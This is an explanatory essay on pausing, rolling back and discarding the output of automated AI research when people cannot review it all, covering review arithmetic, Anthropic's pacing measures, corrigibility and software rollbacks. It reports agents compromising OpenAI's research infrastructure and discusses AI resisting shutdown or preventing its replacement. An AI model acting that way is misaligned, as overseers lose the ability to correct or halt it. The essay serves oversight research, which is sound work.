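# Pausing and Rolling Back Automated AI Research When Humans Cannot Review the Results

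## What an automated research program is, and what it means to halt, revert or discard

An automated research program is a group of AI agents that propose, run and report experiments while people set the goals and receive the results. An agent here is a language model with tools. It can write and run code, read the output and continue for many steps without a new instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use such programs for AI research, so today's models do a large part of the work on their successors.

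Research normally relies on detailed review, in which a competent person checks an individual result well enough to judge whether it is right. Automated programs make this difficult because agents produce results faster than people can read them, and some results may be too hard for their readers to judge. People can still use coarse correction, which means halting the program, rolling it back to an earlier saved state, or discarding its output in bulk. These measures affect good work along with bad, but people can use them without judging every result.

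### One turn of the loop

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The analysis then leads to new ideas, which makes the process a loop.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale version of an automated research program. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People can check the speedup by running the final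 code and timing it.

Most research has no such clock, and in a full program one agent's result becomes another agent's starting point. In an invented example, an agent proposes on Monday that removing near-duplicate documents from the training data will improve a model's reasoning. It writes a filter, trains a small model on the filtered data, finds that the model scores two points higher on a reasoning test, and posts a short report where other agents look for findings. By Tuesday, a second agent is tuning other settings on the filtered data, a third has added the filter to the code that prepares data for every new model, and a fourth has cited the report as a reason to drop a competing idea. A researcher reads one line about the result in a daily summary.

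Suppose the filter has a bug and leaves in many copies of a web page containing the test's questions and answers. The score rose because the model had seen the answers. Every later agent did its own part correctly, but all of their work is unsound. The coarse powers have to deal with this kind of error.

### How far automation has gone in 2026

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It said the remaining human advantage was judgment about which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach.

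Later figures are meant to measure research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and is at least a collaborator in over 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

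KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story, reports that the 26% had been 1% in March and that Claude was fully autonomous in none of the work Anthropic measured. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The figure is less certain than it looks, because the best public measure of how much AI does at Anthropic is largely the product of AI research, and few people outside the company can check it.

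OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. It also reports that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

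The evidence that all this activity produces faster progress is thinner. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily narrow that range.

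### Too much to read

Detailed review can fail because there is too much to review. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) supposes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, and in English it is somewhat less than a word. Together the agents produce 10 million tokens a second, or about 860 billion a day, which Lermen rounds to a trillion.

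He compares this with 1,000 researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they can read 1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day averaged over the week, which he rounds to 100 million. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

This result assumes recent, fast hardware that generates 1,000 tokens a second. It also assumes that the agents as a group are never idle, because when one waits for an experiment, another uses its computing power. Enough computing power must remain to run the experiments, and the researchers must do nothing all week except read. Lermen treats each token as a word, which inflates the ratio by perhaps a third.

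Even if the agents ran at 50 tokens a second and sat idle half the time, which would cut their output by a factor of 40, they would still produce some 250 times what the researchers could read. KSL puts the actual number of agents at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August at about 30,000, three times the number Lermen assumed. Lermen expects the gap to widen. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing capacity, which has been doubling about every seven months, the ratio of agent output to what researchers can read would rise from 10,000 in September 2026 to about a million four years later.

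Nobody needs to read all of those tokens, because most are intermediate reasoning, and a supervisor of human researchers does not read their scratch paper either. Companies cope by having software read the bulk and pass a little to people. At Anthropic, by 凤凰网's account, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look, of which roughly 50 go to a human. But people then depend on the monitor to pick the right 50, and in the invented case above, no transcript contained anything suspicious.

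### Beyond the reader

Review also fails when a reviewer has the result and enough time to read it but cannot tell whether it is right. Chan and colleagues separate this problem from volume by distinguishing how much oversight a research process needs from how much its overseers can give. A large number of experiments increases the oversight needed, while unfamiliar mathematics or errors too subtle for people to notice reduce how much overseers can give.

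Having too many results to review calls for different remedies from having results that reviewers cannot judge. If there are too many, one can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, or review a random sample. If one result in ten is bad, a reviewer who draws 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to set the size of a trial of their proposal, in which auditors question researchers about work the researchers have signed off. Sampling will not find every bad result, but it can reveal that a program has gone wrong. It works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad result. If the reviewer cannot, neither a larger sample nor a slower program helps.

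How much research lies out of reach in this way depends on the field. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a clear metric. Some is ordinary science and mathematics, where people can check whether the data fit the hypothesis or the proof holds. Some is conceptual, and people can do little to evaluate it except think about it, which in his view has a poor record of producing agreement. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating automated research of the first two kinds, and much less so about conceptual research, which includes parts of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend). AI assistants can help a human evaluator, but he doubts they could enable an average crowdworker to judge new work in string theory.

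Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Remarks they collect from staff at AI companies support this. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, describes having no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has written. Both researchers could presumably understand the code if they took the time to read it.

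People who can follow the work but skip it because there is too much of it may soon lose that ability, though. Chan and colleagues note that researchers who stop working hands-on can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A randomized study by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, provides some support for this. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help had a weaker grasp of the concepts and weaker debugging skills.

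### Halting, rolling back and discarding

A **halt** is an order to stop some or all of a program's work, and a pause is a halt that people intend to end. A halt works only if the agents comply or someone shuts off the machines they run on. In both cases, the person giving the order has to know everything that is running, including agents that other agents have started.

OpenAI used the second method in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service on which its training depended. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. A narrower restriction in August, on the Astra model alone, slowed the restricted work but hardly slowed the research organization as a whole, because a partial halt can free computing power for other models. In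 the week after the restriction, the computing power allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was released.

A halt leaves finished work in place. If someone stops every agent in the invented case on Thursday, the faulty filter stays in the data pipeline and will run again as soon as work resumes.

A **rollback** returns a system to a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state of a model, codebase, dataset or body of accepted findings, and drops everything the program has built since, including sound work. The checkpoint must be complete and predate the error. Sunday's copy of the code would restore the filter, but it wouldn't fix a model that had trained on the filtered data on Wednesday or remove Monday's report from the shared findings, where the next agent could read and act on it. The model and the findings need their own checkpoints.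 Bodkin and colleagues observe that flaws that reach a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to train the model again, and that nobody may ever detect them.

To **discard** is to drop a body of output without judging each result in it. A discard can be more selective than a rollback, since one can drop everything that used the filtered data and keep the rest, but only if someone can identify the results that used it. That requires provenance, a record of the model, data, code and earlier results behind each new result. Without that record, one has to keep or drop all of the output. Provenance also makes it possible to quarantine a result, which means keeping people and other agents from using it until someone has vetted or discarded it.

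### Corrigibility, and what it leaves open

All of this assumes that the AI systems let it happen. Lermen points out that developers today expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause, but that none of these options would clearly remain available if a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims misrepresented its intentions and prevented its own replacement.

Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, would keep those options open. The standard account comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. Such a system also repairs broken safety measures, or at least tells the developers about them, and preserves their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself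 or builds new systems.

They also showed why one cannot take this for granted. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being turned off, since an agent that is off achieves nothing. Suppose the designers give the agent one utility function for normal operation and a second, which rewards shutting down, that takes effect when someone presses a button. If the agent expects more utility from normal operation, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects more from shutdown, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The designers can remove both incentives by adding a compensating term that makes the two equal in expectation, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals examined in the paper met all of its conditions.

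Corrigibility is appealing for automated research because nobody knows how to specify exactly the right values for an AI system. A corrigible system does not need them from the start, since people can stop it and fix what they got wrong. Developers could then use imperfect systems on hard problems, including alignment. Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it alone. He describes an arrangement in which automated alignment research continues while people evaluate the work as it appears and intervene only if they identify problems. If the agents were corrigible, those interventions would always succeed.

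The weak point is noticing harmful errors. The chance that overseers stop one is the chance that they notice it, times the chance that they then order the agents to halt, revert or discard the work, times the chance that the agents obey. Making agents more obedient raises only the last of these. If overseers notice one harmful error in ten, the other nine stay in place even when the agents are perfectly obedient.

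Corrigibility in the 2015 sense requires more than obedience. The agent must also not deceive its developers, and must tell them when a safeguard breaks. This helps developers notice a problem when the agent knows about it, but in the invented case the agent does not know that anything is wrong. Its report is honest, the score did rise by two points, and it would have stopped at once if anyone had asked.

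The companies also have not decided in advance what would make them ask. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how automated their research has become, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither had proposed a level on any of these measures that would require work to slow or stop.

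## Pausing so that human review can catch up

When results arrive faster than people can review them, a pause keeps the backlog from growing while reviewers work through it. How much this helps depends on how much of the program stops, how fast the reviewers are, and what people do with the time. Anthropic announced a set of pauses in November 2026, and the gains it reported had little to do with reviewing research.

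### How much to stop

The smallest halt stops one agent, which in the hypothetical case of the faulty filter would be the agent that wrote it. Its unfinished experiments end, and it posts nothing further. But its report is already in the shared findings, and the agents that adopted the filter keep using it. Stopping one agent is enough only if the fault is limited to that agent and someone catches it before the agent has shared anything.

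A wider halt stops a whole line of research, here the filtering of training data. Someone has to decide which work belongs to that line. The agent tuning other settings on the filtered data was working on a different question, so an order to stop work on filtering might not cover it. The order also does not affect findings from this research that the company has already published or built into a model that customers use.

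Overseers can also bar a new model from research while older models keep working. This makes sense when they are worried about the model rather than a particular topic, since a newly trained model may have flaws that nobody has found yet. The bar has to start early, because if the model has already done a week of research, its code is in the codebase and older models are continuing experiments it suggested. Older models can use the computing power that the bar frees, as other models did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August.

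Halting the whole program also stops work nobody had doubts about. Agents may be doing the monitoring and the search for security holes, and an order without exceptions stops them too. The halt does not recall models the company has already released to customers, or stop projects that readers of a published finding may have started. It also leaves earlier decisions in force. In the invented case, one agent dropped a competing idea because of the false result. The halt does not revive that idea, so someone has to remember that the agent dropped it and why.

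Stopping midway can also leave a system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is replacing the passwords on a computing cluster, and has cancelled the old ones but not yet given the new ones to the monitoring software. If it is halted then, the cluster runs unmonitored until someone notices. Similarly, if an agent lifts an access restriction for a short test and is halted before restoring it, the restriction stays lifted. Training runs are easier to interrupt because they can resume from the last checkpoint.

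One remedy is to let each agent finish or undo its current step before it stops. This takes minutes or hours, and it gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm. It therefore works better for a review pause, when nobody suspects an emergency, than for stopping an attack in progress.

### The backlog

Suppose a program delivers 500 results a week and its reviewers can check 50. After four weeks, 1,800 results are waiting for review. If the program then pauses, the reviewers need 36 weeks to clear the backlog, so the program will have run for four weeks out of 40.

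The fraction of time the program can run does not depend on how long each run lasts. If results arrive at a rate *a*, reviewers check them at a rate *r*, and the program runs for a time *T*, the backlog is (*a* − *r*)*T* and clearing it during the pause takes (*a* − *r*)*T*/*r*. The whole cycle lasts *aT*/*r*, so the program runs for a fraction *r*/*a* of it.

On these numbers, a pause is a poor way to get everything reviewed. The program yields 50 reviewed results a week on any schedule, including one where the agents work steadily at a tenth of their speed. Working at that speed would prevent a backlog, and the agents would not spend weeks building on unchecked results.

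A pause helps more if it changes how people review. Researchers who normally direct the agents can review results while the agents are idle. If that triples the review rate to 150 a week, the 1,800 results take 12 weeks to review and the program runs a quarter of the time. Reviewers can also start with the results that the most others depend on. If one of these is wrong and 300 unreviewed results depend on it, they can discard all 300 without reading them and save six weeks at the original rate.

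*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) gives a public example, a system of agents called FARS that takes research from an idea to a finished paper. FARS began running on February 12, 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. If a referee needs a full working day per paper, one referee would take 33 working weeks to read what FARS wrote in two and a half weeks.

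Pal and Mueller built software that maps the papers by topic, novelty and the criticisms they received, so that people can choose which ones to inspect instead of reading them all. In a test on the first 103 papers, they found that an automated reviewer had scored about three-quarters of them within one point of each other, which gives people little help in choosing. They also warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review, and their software does not check whether any paper is correct.

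### Reading a sample

A random sample has to be larger if defects are rarer than the one in ten assumed in the earlier example. If one result in 100 is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* results contains no defective ones is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Reviewers who recognize every defect they see therefore need to review 299 results for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 reviews a week, that takes six weeks instead of 36.

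If they recognize only one defect in five, each draw has a 0.2% chance of exposing one. The reviewers then need the smallest *n* for which 0.998ⁿ is below 5%, which is about 1,500. That is 30 weeks of work and most of the backlog, so sampling hardly saves anything. (Both figures treat the pile as endless. For a pile of exactly 1,800 they fall to about 275 and 1,400.)

A clean sample is also less reassuring when reviewers miss defects. If reviewers find no defects in 299 reviews and would have recognized any that were present, overseers can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. If reviewers recognize only one defect in five, overseers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5%. Overseers can estimate the recognition rate by planting known errors in the work under review and counting how many reviewers catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the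 agents' own.

A sample is also likely to miss a rare error that many other results depend on. If the faulty filter is one result among 1,800, a sample of 299 has a 17% chance of including it. Reviewers would do better to read the most heavily used results in full and sample the rest. If 1% of the 1,800 results are defective, reviewers who find one defect still have 17 to find, and they have to decide whether to keep reading or throw out results in bulk.

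### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several halts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the main one, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times,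 adds that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a qualified agency increase it substantially. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

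Anthropic also held back models it had already trained. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests, were not yet good enough. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. In Amodei's own text, the six weeks apply to pretraining, although CyberScoop describes them as a delay to a model's release.

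*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) has the fullest list of what Anthropic did with the time. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving, including several of the most senior leads. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models. Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

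None of these reported gains came from people working through a backlog of research results. The security fixes came from searching the company's systems for weaknesses, and the staff moves strengthened alignment and security work. The fixes come closest to a review of past output, because Claude has written most of Anthropic's recent code and some of the 18,000 issues were presumably in code that nobody had read closely. But a search for security holes would not have found the faulty filter, which does not help an attacker. Testing a model before staff use it widely is also a kind of review, but of the model rather than the research it has done.

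Anthropic could have used the time to review research, and the earlier arithmetic suggests how much it could have reviewed. In the invented program, reviewers who check 50 results a week would check 100 in 14 days, 300 in six weeks (just enough for the sample of 299), and about 430 to 640 in 60 to 90 days. The backlog of 1,800 would shrink only if the agents stopped producing results, and neither of Anthropic's measures requires that. Research can continue before pretraining begins, and older models can keep working while a new one is on hold.

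The waiting period is better suited to checking a new model before other work depends on it. Reviewers can test the model for 14 days without having to trace its influence through thousands of later experiments. People could also allow its use in research only after showing that they understand the work, for example through the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

### How much time the measures gain

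A day after the essay, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published estimates of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland used the group's model to project when AI will fully automate AI research and development, and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay these milestones by a median of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. For this longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in the models.

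The six-week delay to pretraining gains much less time. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research and development continue in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions, and they measure when capabilities arrive, not how the delay affects security. If someone stole a model's weights before Anthropic had secured them, the thief could run the model without any of Anthropic's controls, and a later halt would not stop the stolen copy.

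Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a pause. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public statement about this would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

### The dispute over stopping

Amodei wants to slow AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he explains why he now wants to slow down, though he saw little sense in it in 2023. Researchers could not learn much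 about controlling dangerous models from the weak models of 2023, he argues, but current models offer plenty to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland's estimates suggest that Amodei's waiting period would not provide that year or two. Even the 60-to-90-day version gains less than half a year. Amodei also proposes other measures, including giving the government the power to block training and release when the risk is unacceptable.

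The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. An early pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

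The two sides also differ on what to restrict. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power companies use for AI research and development, but he prefers to block the training and deployment of new models until the safeguards are ready, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit computing power. With less computing power, companies run fewer experiments, so people have fewer results to check each week. Blocking unsafe models doesn't reduce the number of results until someone has judged a model unsafe, and Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because no one can yet measure the risk well.

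In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days negligible. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If no progress happens during the waits, they add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and Lifland's much smaller estimates for other milestones suggest that he is right, since a company whose older models keep working still makes progress during a 14-day wait. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so.

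The usual reply is that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping looks like a bad choice as long as the others continue.

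The conclusion can change if stopping might persuade the others to stop too. Suppose that a general stop would go well 95% of the time, and that the others would follow Anthropic with probability *s*. Stopping is then the better choice when 0.95*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*) is greater than 0.80, or when *s* is above about 57%. These numbers are invented, but the two sides do disagree about how large *s* is. People who favor stopping alone expect it to draw attention and put pressure on the other companies, while their opponents expect those companies to take advantage of the pause.

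The figure of 80% also depends on how much Anthropic's progress speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks the influence it gives Anthropic over safety practices elsewhere justifies this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, the outcome with a careful leader is less safe than RogerDearnaley's comparison assumes.

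Some proposals try to spare developers the choice between stopping alone and carrying on. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause certain research. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too, and they all resume only when they have met predefined safety thresholds. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, if the others comply. One version of the scheme is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

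Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. Companies would move the affected staff and computing power to safety research and to applying AI in other fields, so innovation as a whole need not slow down. Fist and Khan also want to lengthen the American lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks. A reader of their article pointed out that lengthening the lead may require the same fast progress that they want to be able to restrain.

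### Checking that research has stopped

Anyone who pauses expecting others to do the same needs a way to check that they have. An outsider with enough access may be able to verify a single company's pause. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators with access much like an employee's. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. If Anthropic keeps records of which model carries out each task, an evaluator could see whether a new model had done any work during its 14 days.

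Evaluators would find it harder to judge the purpose of the work. According to Parekh, Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security during the wait, but not to make future models more capable. A tool that finds bugs in training code can serve both purposes. Evaluators would have to examine what the model did and where the results went, and like the program's other reviewers, they would struggle with the volume and difficulty of the material.

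A halt across many companies and countries is even harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 mechanisms for an international agreement that bans some AI research. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. Its program offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to station auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also have AI systems screen code and experiment logs for forbidden research, or require that declared chips run only approved models. Scher cautions that some mechanisms are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

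Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The H100 is a standard AI processor, and a single server can hold eight of them. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster this small in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need far more chips, which would make it easier for inspectors to find.

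Verifying a pause also becomes harder as AI systems do more of the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview and watch. AI systems that do research are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. However, inspectors could monitor the AI systems they know about much more closely than they could monitor people, because doing so raises fewer legal and moral objections.

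## Rolling back first and diagnosing later

A pause keeps new errors out of a system but leaves the old ones in place. Software companies face a similar problem when they release a faulty version of a program, and many restore the last working version before looking for the cause. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's rule that a team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release "rolls back first and investigates the problem second". The rule is attractive for automated research because people can follow it without understanding the system they are correcting. However, it relies on conditions that are usually present in software but often missing in research.

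### From release to diagnosis

The practice begins before anything has gone wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its workbook on running large services, describes a method in which a team first gives a new version to a small part of the service, called the canary. The rest of the service, called the control, keeps the old version. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests, only 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests fail.

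Amazon releases software in a similar way. AWS (2021), the company's cloud computing business, described its routine in comments to the US standards agency NIST. A change goes first to a single machine or its equivalent, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in a region, and then to larger and larger groups of regions. After each stage, Amazon lets the change "bake", which means waiting while software monitors for harm that is slow to appear. The wait is at least an hour after the single machine and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days.

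The team also needs metrics to judge whether the new version is healthy. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen, and favoring those that best reveal problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. The team compares the canary with the control over the same period. If it compared the service before and after the release, it might mistake the difference between a weekend and a Monday for an effect of the new version.

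If the measures look bad, the team reverts the change. At Amazon, the deployment system restores the previous version without a human decision when an alarm goes off. The rollback is often under way by the time the on-call engineer starts work.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers facing a major outage to ignore the instinct to search for the cause and first get the system working as well as possible, much as a pilot in an emergency must keep flying the plane. They should save logs and other evidence along the way so that they can find the cause later.

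The main alternative to rolling back is to patch the new version and release it again. Hilton advises against this for serious bugs, because engineers who write a fix under pressure make mistakes. At Google, hurried fixes have failed to solve the original problem or made it worse, and each one takes the system further from a properly tested state.

### Why it works without understanding

A rollback helps with many different faults, so a team can use one before identifying the fault. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* explains that a team with only problem-specific fixes cannot help its users until it understands the problem in detail, and that reaching that understanding faster is very hard.

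The team is still guessing that the latest change caused the trouble. In software this is a good guess. Google finds that new code and new settings trigger most of its incidents, and Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that the company's own changes triggered 73% of its customer-facing incidents. Slack also reports that the hours of customer impact from these incidents fell by 90% between a peak in early 2024 and January 2025, with a sharp drop after it introduced automatic rollbacks. Measuring from the peak makes the improvement look larger, and Slack was making other improvements at the same time, but the timing suggests that the rollbacks helped.

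Acting on the guess also has few downsides. The old version was serving customers until recently, so the team knows it works. The harm usually shows within minutes or days, before much else has changed. The change is also small, so the team loses little by undoing it. Google recommends small, frequent releases partly for this reason.

The old version must also still be able to run. The most common obstacle, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the data it saves, the old version cannot read that data after a rollback. Amazon avoids this by releasing the change in two steps. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, a few days later, writes the new format. If the second release fails, the team can return to the first without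 losing access to any data, but it can no longer safely return to the original version.

Companies also practice rolling back. Hilton recommends that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so to see whether it works. Willison (2022) quotes the engineers of Amazon's DynamoDB database, who learned that a rolled-back system may differ from the one they started with, and that testing often leaves out the rollback procedure. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that for embodied agents, such as robots, rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when conditions such as sensor noise changed after an upgrade, and performance recovered only partially.

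### Knight Capital, August 2012

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight's attempt to roll back its software made the problem worse. The fullest official account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked.

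On August 1, orders began to arrive with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled, without retesting the rest of Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders without limit. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

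Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders triggered it there as well.

The staff guessed, as people usually do, that the newest code was at fault. But the version they restored was not known to be good, since Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years. The old code had been harmless as long as no orders carried the flag, but incoming orders still carried it after the staff removed the new code. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a similar problem in five representative systems for saving and restoring AI agents. Even a perfectly restored agent could resume with a combination of internal state, assumptions and outside effects that had never existed before.

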